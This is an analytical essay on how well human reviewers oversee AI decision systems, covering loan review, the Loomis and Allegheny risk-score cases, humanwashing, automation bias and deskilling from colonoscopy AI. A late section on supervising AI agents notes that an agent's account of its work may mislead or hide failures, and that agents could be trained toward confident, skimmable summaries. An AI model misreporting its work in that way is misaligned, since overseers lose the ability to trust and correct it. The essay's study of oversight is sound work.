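Small tests give imprecise estimates. If an officer reviews 200 files and the system is wrong on 10% of them, he has 20 errors to catch. If he catches 8, the best estimate of h is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. If the system were wrong on only 2% of files, he would have just 4 errors to catch, so h is harder to estimate when the system is more accurate. Auditors can plant extra errors, but officers who see unusually many may become more suspicious than they are at work.

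The test also needs cases where the right answer is known. Auditors can establish whether a debt was misread or a document was missing, but not whether a customer the bank refused would have repaid. They must choose a definition of fairness before they can test for it, and Langer and colleagues note that the available definitions can't all be satisfied at once. An officer may also behave differently when he knows he is being tested, and the result may no longer hold after a model update or a change of staff. How often to repeat the test is an open question.

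An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for mandatory randomised trials as part of the assessment of high-risk systems. It argued that if reviewers could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in that form. The Act's text on oversight does not require such trials. Requiring every deployer to run them would be a heavy burden on small companies, although a provider could test a loan model once with officers from several banks and share the results. Each bank would still have to check whether its own officers had similar files, time and authority to those in the test.

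Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss a bank whose checklist result is clear but whose officers don't catch errors. A small routine measurement would be a better trigger. For example, a second person could re-examine a random sample of overridden and confirmed files without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If the overrides were wrong as often as right, the bank would have a reason to pay for a full test, even if its paperwork was complete.

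## Why having a human reviewer can give false comfort

Suppose the bank truthfully tells customers and the regulator that a person reviews every refusal, but never checks whether its officers' overrides are right. Customers and the regulator conclude that the loan system is safe. This is false comfort, which means being confident that a system is safe because a human reviews it when nobody has shown that the review reduces harm. The officers may turn out to be good reviewers, but the bank had no evidence of that when it made the statement.

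### Green's argument

Green argues that policies on human oversight create false comfort on a large scale. The argument is about government algorithms, though most of it carries over to a bank:

1. Policies allow organisations to use risky algorithms on condition that a person reviews the results.
2. People cannot reliably do the reviewing that these policies call for.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and they move the blame for harm from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

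The step to the third claim assumes that agencies would have rejected some systems without a promise of human review. If they would have bought the same systems anyway, the promise made little difference. Green supports the step with documents in which officials answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the people who can override it. These documents show that officials expect the answer to reassure, but not how many systems agencies would have rejected without a promise of review.

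The claim about blame depends less on how well people review. Green argues that even reliable reviewers would draw attention away from the leaders and vendors who decided to use the algorithm.

One argument about overrides doesn't depend on experiments. An agency might want frequent overrides because it doubts the algorithm's accuracy, or because the algorithm ignores something the decision requires. In either case, Green says, the agency should improve the algorithm, and stop using it if that fails. This is persuasive when a fault is common and known. A bank whose model uses outdated incomes in one of every ten files should fix the data before asking officers to correct for the errors. The argument is less persuasive for rare circumstances. The bank can't design its model to account for every possible letter about a repaid debt, and a model that misses a few may still be worth using.

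### How much policies rely on the reviewer

The first claim fits rules on "solely" automated decisions, because a reviewer's presence can determine whether those rules apply. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe a similar incentive in the AI Liability Directive, an EU proposal that the Commission later withdrew. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say their systems had a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did.

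The claim fits the AI Act less well. A provider cannot make a high-risk system lawful just by adding a credit officer, since the Act also imposes duties on matters such as input data and monitoring. In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) notes that the American states of Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana similarly combine human review with system inventories and impact assessments. He still worries that review will become the main safeguard and that policymakers will "confuse human presence with human judgment".

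Human review is one of several reasons for permitting an AI system, and its importance depends on the other evidence for the system. If independent tests have shown that a loan model is accurate and fair, the bank loses little when its officers' reviews add nothing. Without such tests, those reviews may be the only reason for confidence in the model's decisions.

### Two courts and their risk scores

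Green's most detailed example is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with a similar group. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the tool among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

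Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because the developer kept its method secret, so he could not test the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took gender into account. The court ruled against him. It expected judges to "exercise discretion when assessing a COMPAS risk score", just as corrections staff should disregard a score that conflicts with the other facts. The state's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with such a tool in about 10% of cases.

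The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not rely on discretion alone. It barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn that:

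- the developer has kept the method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

Finally, the court found that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight". The judge had said after sentencing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it.

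Green sees a contradiction in the court's rule. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that can't change any. But the rule leaves room for a score to matter. If the other facts would support either strict or light conditions of supervision, the score could tip the choice without being the only ground for it.

The court's treatment of Loomis's own sentence is harder to defend. It found that the score made no difference, relying heavily on the judge's later account of his reasoning. But the judge had named the tool at sentencing, and people often misjudge what has influenced them. If his account was right, the score didn't affect the sentence, so the case isn't an example of discretion correcting a bad score either.

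Six years earlier, the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) had accepted the use of two assessment tools in sentencing. One was the LSI-R, a scored questionnaire that a probation officer completes, partly from subjective judgments about matters such as the offender's attitudes and companions. The court left it to "the sound discernment and discretion of trial judges" to give the results appropriate weight, but it also reviewed the research and found the tools reliable enough to consider.

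The Indiana ruling would still be supported by that finding of reliability without the judges' discretion. In Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that it was in no position to assess the science on COMPAS, so its ruling depended more on judges using the score well. Loomis is therefore the better example of a risky tool being accepted because humans review its output. Judges can exercise real discretion, as a Dane County judge did in frequently departing from a different risk score. But seeing that score's recommendation did not measurably improve the judge's decisions.

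A ruling like this can also help to sell the tool. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a notice from COMPAS's vendor, equivant, carries the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The notice quotes the court's condition that judges observe its limits and warnings, but a reader who stops at the headline learns only that a supreme court has approved the product.

### Allegheny County's assurance

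Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline uses a risk score. In a 2019 document that Green quotes, the county wrote that this tool has "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers are willing to use their own discretion.

Workers in Allegheny County often disagreed with the county's screening tool. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they agreed with only 61% of its marks for automatic referral, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

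It is unclear whether this discretion prevents harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the county's staff noticed some miscalculated scores, but did not find that their overrides reduced errors overall. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found that the tool did not significantly change the consistency of decisions within age or racial groups, but noted that the sample was probably too small to detect such changes. This evidence is consistent with the county's claim but too weak to establish it. The claim also matters outside Pennsylvania because the county has advised other jurisdictions on similar models, according to the DHS page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

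### Quasi-automation, moral crumple zones and humanwashing

Quasi-automation is one of several easily confused terms that critics of nominal review use, and it concerns how a decision is made. The EDPS, which takes the term from Wagner (2019), applies it to decisions that people make under the influence of a system's recommendations. Read literally, that would include a recommendation that prompts Anna to find a debt she had overlooked, which is what a good tool should do. The term is more useful when limited to cases where the reviewer has the formal power to decide but accepts the output mainly because a system produced it, as with Ben's refusals. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated wherever operators rely heavily on recommendations, and to oversee it accordingly.

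A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the people behind it. Elish, a researcher who studies automation and responsibility, compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash and absorbs the force. Ben would be the bank's moral crumple zone if one of his refusals led to a lawsuit and the bank dismissed him for carelessness but changed nothing else.

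Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false face-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed its human operators. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said face recognition had not failed, although he had earlier admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green accepts that the investigation was poor, so the officers were not simply scapegoats. But they had not chosen to use a system that was nearly always wrong, and the chief left that choice out of his explanation.

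The operator is not always the only one blamed. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show. According to the EDPS, they also found that Uber's design had not adequately ensured that she supervised the car. The law can also help to keep responsibility with the organisation. The AI Act places oversight duties on providers and deployers, so a bank that assigns an untrained officer has broken its own obligation, even if it blames him.

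Humanwashing concerns how an organisation describes its system. Wilson and colleagues compare it to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how green its products are. They object especially to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, a control loop is an actual circuit in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the machine. A loan decision has no such return path, so the phrase gives readers little information about what the credit officer sees, when he can step in or whether doing so makes a difference.

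They suggest asking whether the human takes part in training the system or in its decisions and, if in its decisions, what effect the person has and whether anyone has evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect, they conclude that the claim is probably humanwashing. The questions are good, but the conclusion is a little hasty. A bank may not have measured its officers' work because it sincerely assumed that they helped. Its customers would be equally misled, but a regulator might reasonably treat that bank differently from one that measured the benefit, found none and kept advertising human review.

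The three problems can occur separately. If a bank openly says that its model decides and Ben only processes the result, its decisions are quasi-automated, but the bank is not humanwashing. Anna might review carefully and still take the blame for a fault in the model that she could not have found in any file.

### Who is reassured

The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates each with a case. It warns that organisations and the people affected may expect operators to catch every anomaly. Lawmakers who share such simple assumptions may write duties that are too vague to work.

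Organisations may assume that a decision is not automated if a person makes it. Police in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say, but observers reported that they frequently followed the tool. Organisations may also rely on staff to make up for a weak product. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers expected doctors to catch the mistakes, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its advice. The EDPS adds that a company that trusts its reviewers may test its system less thoroughly and end up with a worse one.

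Having the formal power to override an algorithm doesn't guarantee that reviewers can use it, though lawmakers may assume it does. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. The rules let advisers override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Explanations can also lead reviewers to worse decisions, even though lawmakers may expect them to make reviewers more critical. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS describes, wrong recommendations for antidepressants led to significantly worse choices when they came with simple, easily understood explanations. A duty to explain can still be useful. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations can reduce overreliance if using them takes less effort than doing the task alone and people have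 a reason to look closely.

The people affected may believe an official has checked their case. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review. A recipient who trusted that review might have doubted her own records instead of disputing the debt. Review can also come too late to protect someone. If a system wrongly flags a man for arrest, an officer who looks more closely may release him, but the police will already have stopped him.

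These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often, because the EDPS chose them as illustrations. Some involve drivers or pilots who must take control of a machine within seconds, which is a different task from reading a loan file. The report from Durham, like any evidence based on agreement rates, also calls for caution, because officers who often follow a tool may be right to do so.

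### Evidence from laboratories and from practice

One objection to Green's argument is that much of the evidence against reviewers comes from experiments with invented cases and low stakes. This weakens the claim that people cannot review reliably, though nobody knows whether the experiments overstate or understate the problem. A real credit officer may try harder because a family's home depends on the loan, or less hard because it is his fortieth file of the day. Spatola reports that in his research, tools that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, after which people missed even obvious errors. If the same happens at work, short experiments understate the problem.

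Evidence from practice is mixed. Green cites research in which London police judged a face-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Other studies he cites found that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. The overrides alone do not prove the judges were wrong, because they may have weighed factors the score left out. The racial difference is more troubling, although defendants with the same score could still differ in ways the judges knew about.

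Other officials did better. Green acknowledges that the hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors, and the judge in Dane County imposed less unnecessary cash bail than would have resulted from following the risk score. Green's statement that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions" is therefore too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that nobody should assume a reviewer protects people until someone has tested it. That makes untested assurances false comfort, but it doesn't show that reviewers in general are useless.

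### Compared with what?

Officials in Allegheny County defend their tool by comparing it with what came before. The NCJA, an American criminal-justice association, quotes Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, as saying that workers should not have to make some 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". Allegheny County DHS (2024) adds that its screeners had no assessment tool before this one. It also argues that the manual checklists used elsewhere leave out relevant factors, contain subjective entries and are easy to fill in incorrectly. These are reasons to expect the tool to improve decisions, but they don't show whether it did.

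Suppose the bank's officers got 200 of 1,000 loan decisions wrong before the bank bought the system. The system alone would get 100 wrong, and with officers reviewing the system's decisions, the bank gets 105 wrong. The bank can truthfully say its decisions have improved, but not that its officers protect customers from the system's mistakes.

The comparison with unaided people weakens the third step of Green's argument, but not the claim about reviewers, since an organisation may have good reason to adopt a flawed algorithm if its previous decisions were worse. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, and wants governments to show an improvement before they adopt a tool. He also points out that an agency that rejects a particular algorithm need not keep its old practice, because it could reform its decisions in other ways.

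A lower error total can also hide a change in who is affected. If the 200 old mistakes were spread across all customers and most of the 105 new ones fall on the self-employed, that group may be worse off than before. Self-employed customers are then the ones who most need a reviewer who can spot the system's mistakes.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A woman the bank has refused may want a person to hear her case even if that person is no more accurate than the system. Human review can show her respect, let her contest the refusal and make someone answer for it. Green accepts part of this argument, agreeing that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

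This objection affects the second claim, because the policies may require reviewers to do more than prevent errors. A review that fails to catch errors could still give the customer a hearing. Ben's review doesn't, because he hasn't read her file. He can't consider her circumstances, and he can explain the refusal only by repeating what the system recommended.

Contesting a decision also requires knowing what produced it. AP (2022) reported that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so they can't be sure what part the tool played. Loomis was in a better position because his report listed 21 questions and answers behind the assessment, including that he had 12 previous arrests. He could have challenged a wrong answer, but not the weight COMPAS gave each answer, because the developer kept the weights secret.

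Wisconsin judges must name independent grounds for a sentence, which makes them more answerable. When a judge gives reasons in open court, the defendant can challenge those reasons on appeal and another court can examine them. This may justify keeping a human decision-maker even where the score predicts reoffending better than the judge does. But the value of an explanation isn't evidence that the system is safe. A bank could honestly promise a refused customer that an officer will listen to her and explain the decision, without claiming that this makes the system more accurate.

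### Whether better review would remove the problem

It may be possible to fix weak review, as the second half of the EDPS's briefing assumes. If fixes work, they undermine the claim that people cannot review reliably, and the case against relying on reviewers at all depends on that claim. Green expects research to bring some improvement, for example by having people form a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's suggestion. That did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds, but it could still work in other settings.

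In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation that casts doubt on human review. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the same operator to check that it is working. She called this an "impossible task". It is most difficult when the reviewer sees only what the system has already processed. However, a credit officer does not have to predict defaults better than the model to notice that a customer's file contains a letter the model has not taken into account.

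Green also replies that even perfect reviewers could not make an unjust system acceptable. They might make matters worse, because critics would find it harder to argue against a system with good quality control. This applies to police face recognition, where many opponents would object to the surveillance itself even if every match were correct. It applies much less to lending. Most people accept that a bank may estimate whether a customer will repay, and their complaints are about wrong or unequal refusals. A review that demonstrably prevented those refusals would give them good reason for confidence.

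The fact that human review can be improved doesn't justify confidence in a review that hasn't been. Until the bank has evidence that its officers catch more mistakes than they add, it can't claim that their review reduces mistakes. The officers also can't make all the improvements themselves. The EDPS asks for enough time to examine each case, stable working conditions and an assurance that staff will not suffer for overriding the system, and only their employer can provide these.

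## Outside conditions that change how the AI and its reviewer perform

Outside conditions are anything outside both the AI model and the reviewer's mind that changes how either performs. The bank sets several of them when it decides how many files its credit officer gets each day, which customers go through the system, and what happens to him after an override turns out badly. A ten-hour shift is an outside condition, but the tiredness it causes is not, because that is in the officer's mind. The screen that shows him the score is also an outside condition, because it isn't part of the model that computes the score.

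### What the conditions act on

Gaube and colleagues divide the factors behind effective oversight into human, technical and organisational ones. Organisational factors include available time and clear responsibilities. This division helps a bank work out which department to ask. To trace how a condition leads to a wrong decision, it is more useful to ask whether the condition affects the AI's accuracy, the reviewer's ability to recognise an error, or their willingness to override one they have recognised.

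Ability and willingness together determine h, the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrides. If he recognises a share c of the errors and acts on a share w of those, then h = c·w. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the number of errors that get past him is

1,000 × e × (1 − c·w),

where e is the system's error rate. If the system is wrong on 10% of files, and he recognises half its errors and acts on 80% of those, 60 of the 100 errors get past him.

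| What the condition acts on | Conditions | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy (e) | Changed population, poor input data, physical setting, fit with existing work | Branch staff scan payslips badly, so the system misreads incomes |
| The reviewer's ability to recognise errors (c) | Time per case, volume, long stretches without errors, loss of practice | The officer has four minutes per file |
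| The reviewer's willingness to override (w) | Authority, targets, managers, fear of blame | His manager keeps a list of overrides that ended in default |

A heavy workload can leave reviewers less time to read a file and make it more of a burden to write the reason for an override. Laws mostly affect performance by changing the other conditions. The AI Act requires reviewers to have training and authority, which can raise c and w, but only once the bank changes how its officers work.

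### Customers, data and surroundings

A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. Suppose the bank's model is right about 96% of employed customers and 85% of self-employed ones. If one customer in ten is self-employed, it is wrong about 5.1% of all customers. If the bank starts lending to more tradespeople and the self-employed share rises to four in ten, the model is wrong about 8.4%.

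This makes review more valuable if the officer performs as before. An officer who overrides 40% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones would remove about 1 error per 1,000 files before the change and about 15 after it. But he may not notice the change, because the model still produces a score for a one-year-old business, just as it does for a civil servant.

The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a person when it encounters an unusual situation. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may keep operating unless its designers have given it a way to hand over. In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The training data contained too few such situations.

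The physical setting and existing routines also affect how the AI and its users perform. In Thailand, nurses used to photograph the eyes of people with diabetes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a deep-learning system that could in principle detect signs of disease in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use in eleven clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai and interviewed the nurses (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They found that several features of the social and physical surroundings affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* calls the study one of the first of its kind to be published. A commentator wrote in *From Proof of Concept to Production* that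 the technology was not yet working well in practice.

Observation and interviews can show what goes wrong in a clinic, but they can't measure how much those problems reduce accuracy. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was right about sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. This result is consistent with the fieldwork, because a system can identify eye disease accurately and still fit poorly into a clinic's routine. The study referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, for reasons that included disease, unusable photographs and poor eyesight. Neither the accuracy figure nor the overall referral rate shows how often a poor photograph was the reason.

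More recent research on colonoscopy also suggests that an AI tool's benefit depends on who uses it and where. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected polyps on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

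The gain in adenoma detection from AI can be smaller outside randomised trials. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports detection rates of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it across 17,604 examinations. AI made no significant difference to the detection of advanced adenomas. The doctors, patients and products differed from those in the randomised trials, so the setting alone may not explain the smaller gain.

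Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. With AI, the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among inexperienced doctors. Among experienced doctors it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which was not a statistically significant change. Some doctors found the tool's sound signal disturbing, and false markings could be exhausting. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software and so used it less effectively.

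### Time, volume and rare errors

Suppose a credit officer needs ten minutes to read a loan file properly and catches half of the system's errors in the files he reads. If he gets 40 files in an eight-hour day, he can read them all and catches 50% of the errors. If he gets 120, he can read at most 48 and has to confirm the system's decisions on the other 72 without reading them. He then catches only 20% of the errors, unless he can guess which files are more likely to contain them.

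He would still find slightly more errors per day than before, because he reads 48 files instead of 40. A manager who counted his correct overrides might therefore think review was working as well as ever, although each customer's chance of protection had fallen by more than half.

The EDPS describes content moderators, often employed by subcontractors of large technology companies, who have only seconds to judge material that an automated system has flagged. It also cites research by Cummings which suggests that time pressure can worsen automation bias, particularly in aviation. The experimental evidence is less clear. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not reliably change how selectively they followed the chatbot. A hurried loan officer will probably make more mistakes, but it is less certain that he will defer more to the AI.

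Extra time helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence against a partner. According to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to use them in their decisions.

Rare errors create a different difficulty, because the reviewer must keep looking for errors while finding almost none. An officer who reviews 200 files a week will see about two wrong recommendations a week if the system errs once in 100 files, but only about one every five weeks if it errs once in 1,000.

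Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a well-known example of a person failing at this kind of watch. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from a crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, found that the car's system did not recognise her as a jaywalking pedestrian and that its braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision (KPBS, 2019). According to METRO Magazine, the modified Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking were also off while Uber's system drove, so the operator was the last safeguard.

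The operator of Uber's automated car had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes when it hit a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that she was looking down toward the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. At 39 miles per hour, the car covered about 17 metres in that second. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

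The crash is a poor example of attention fading over a long watch, because her phone distracted her throughout a short trip. It fits better with the idea that people stop watching a machine they expect to handle the task, though one crash can't show how common this is. Experiments provide firmer evidence. In the flight simulator, people with a computer aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than people who worked without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite two other experiments. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was also checking for polyps. In the other, physicians became worse at finding breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. All three experiments concern the presence of an aid, so they don't show how much the rarity of its errors adds to the effect.

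A credit officer has minutes rather than a second to react, but if he misses an error, he gets no signal as obvious as a collision.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on an AI for months might become worse at the task, which researchers call deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this at four Polish clinics that began using an AI polyp-detection tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on, so the team could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

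| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the tool made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it.

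The last row of the table makes this explanation less certain. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was lower than before the tool arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Something else may have lowered detection in all examinations after the tool arrived, or the doctors' own search may have become worse, with the AI only partly making up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups have also become used to it.

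Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, offers a different explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. But their total workload may have grown much less, which weakens this explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more of the diagnostic examinations that the study counted. The suspension also brought in more patients from the waiting list, who may have differed from earlier patients in ways the analysis did not capture.

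Part of the decline could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063).

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this dangerous only if an organisation fails to preserve the skills its staff need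 when the tool is absent or wrong.

The difference between habit and skill matters because a doctor can presumably change a habit back faster than he can relearn a skill. The Norwegian trial measured performance after the AI was gone, and Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from before the AI was introduced. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, and experienced doctors from 28.3% to 27.2%. The Polish doctors, however, were still using the AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the tool is gone.

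Their results don't rule out a lasting decline. Among experienced doctors, the odds of detection were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), before adjusting for differences between patients. The corresponding Polish estimate was 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90), so the intervals overlap. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a decline.

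Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Their analysis of 4,712 patients over three years found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. That counts against the idea that alternating always makes doctors worse, although Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

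The Polish result is therefore a warning that needs confirmation. Budzyń and colleagues replied to their critics that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that using AI reduces clinicians' skills. None of these studies examined lending. Young credit officers may face a different problem, because they may never have learned to judge a file without a score.

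### The strain of supervising AI agents

Most of the evidence so far concerns systems that produce one output at a time. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses many of its actions itself. At the bank, an agent might collect a customer's statements, query a debt register, calculate her income and draft a refusal. If it misreads the register, the mistake affects every later step, and the officer who reads the finished letter may not see where it began.

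In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make this kind of supervision very hard. The user has to pursue his own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging their accuracy and safety, and anticipating their consequences. Repeated requests for approval can lead to "approval fatigue", where he stops paying close attention to what he approves. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and exchanges with other software faster than he can read them, and its account of what it did may be misleading or conceal a failure.

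People take shortcuts under these conditions. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. An officer might similarly read the agent's summary instead of the bank statements, and would then have no reason to look for a document the summary omitted.

They mainly claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Bainbridge's irony of automation, adding that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets at the work they may suddenly have to take over. But much of their evidence comes from chatbot users, people writing essays and programmers describing their own experience. It doesn't measure whether the same people become worse at supervising agents over months or years. They make a stronger case that the job is demanding than that it erodes the skills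 it requires, and the colonoscopy studies show how difficult it is to establish that skills erode.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This is a good reason why supervising agents is harder than evaluating search results, but only studies over time can show whether people adapt.

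Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, developers may end up training agents to produce more of them, which would make careful review even less likely. This hypothesis combines several known tendencies, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that the loop has happened.

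### Authority, targets and fear of blame

A reviewer may recognise an error and still confirm the decision. Suppose Anna thinks the system was probably wrong to refuse a loan. If she grants it and the customer defaults, her manager will ask why she ignored the system, but if she confirms a wrong refusal, the bank will probably never find out.

Let p be the probability, in her view, that the refusal is wrong. Let v be how much she cares about sparing a customer a wrongful refusal, and b how much she minds being blamed for a default. She will override only if

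p·v > (1 − p)·b, which means p > b ÷ (b + v).

She has to be more than 50% sure if blame (b) and v are equal, and more than 80% sure if blame weighs four times as much. She doesn't overtrust the system, so a lesson on automation bias wouldn't change her decision.

The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, similarly says that doctors might find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it. Spatola extends the argument to workplaces, where scarce time, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make reliance on a system "socially and cognitively rational". These accounts of people's incentives are plausible, but none measures how often fear prevents a justified override. The professionals interviewed after the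 Joint Research Centre's experiment put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which suggests that loyalty can have a similar effect.

Some people involved in oversight have no authority to act on their doubts. In 2020, Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The group's position resembles that of a credit officer who can comment on a score but cannot change the decision, although the group did not review individual grades.

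Advisers in Poland's employment service had formal authority to change a job seeker's category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers under these managers lost that authority in practice, whatever they thought of the algorithm.

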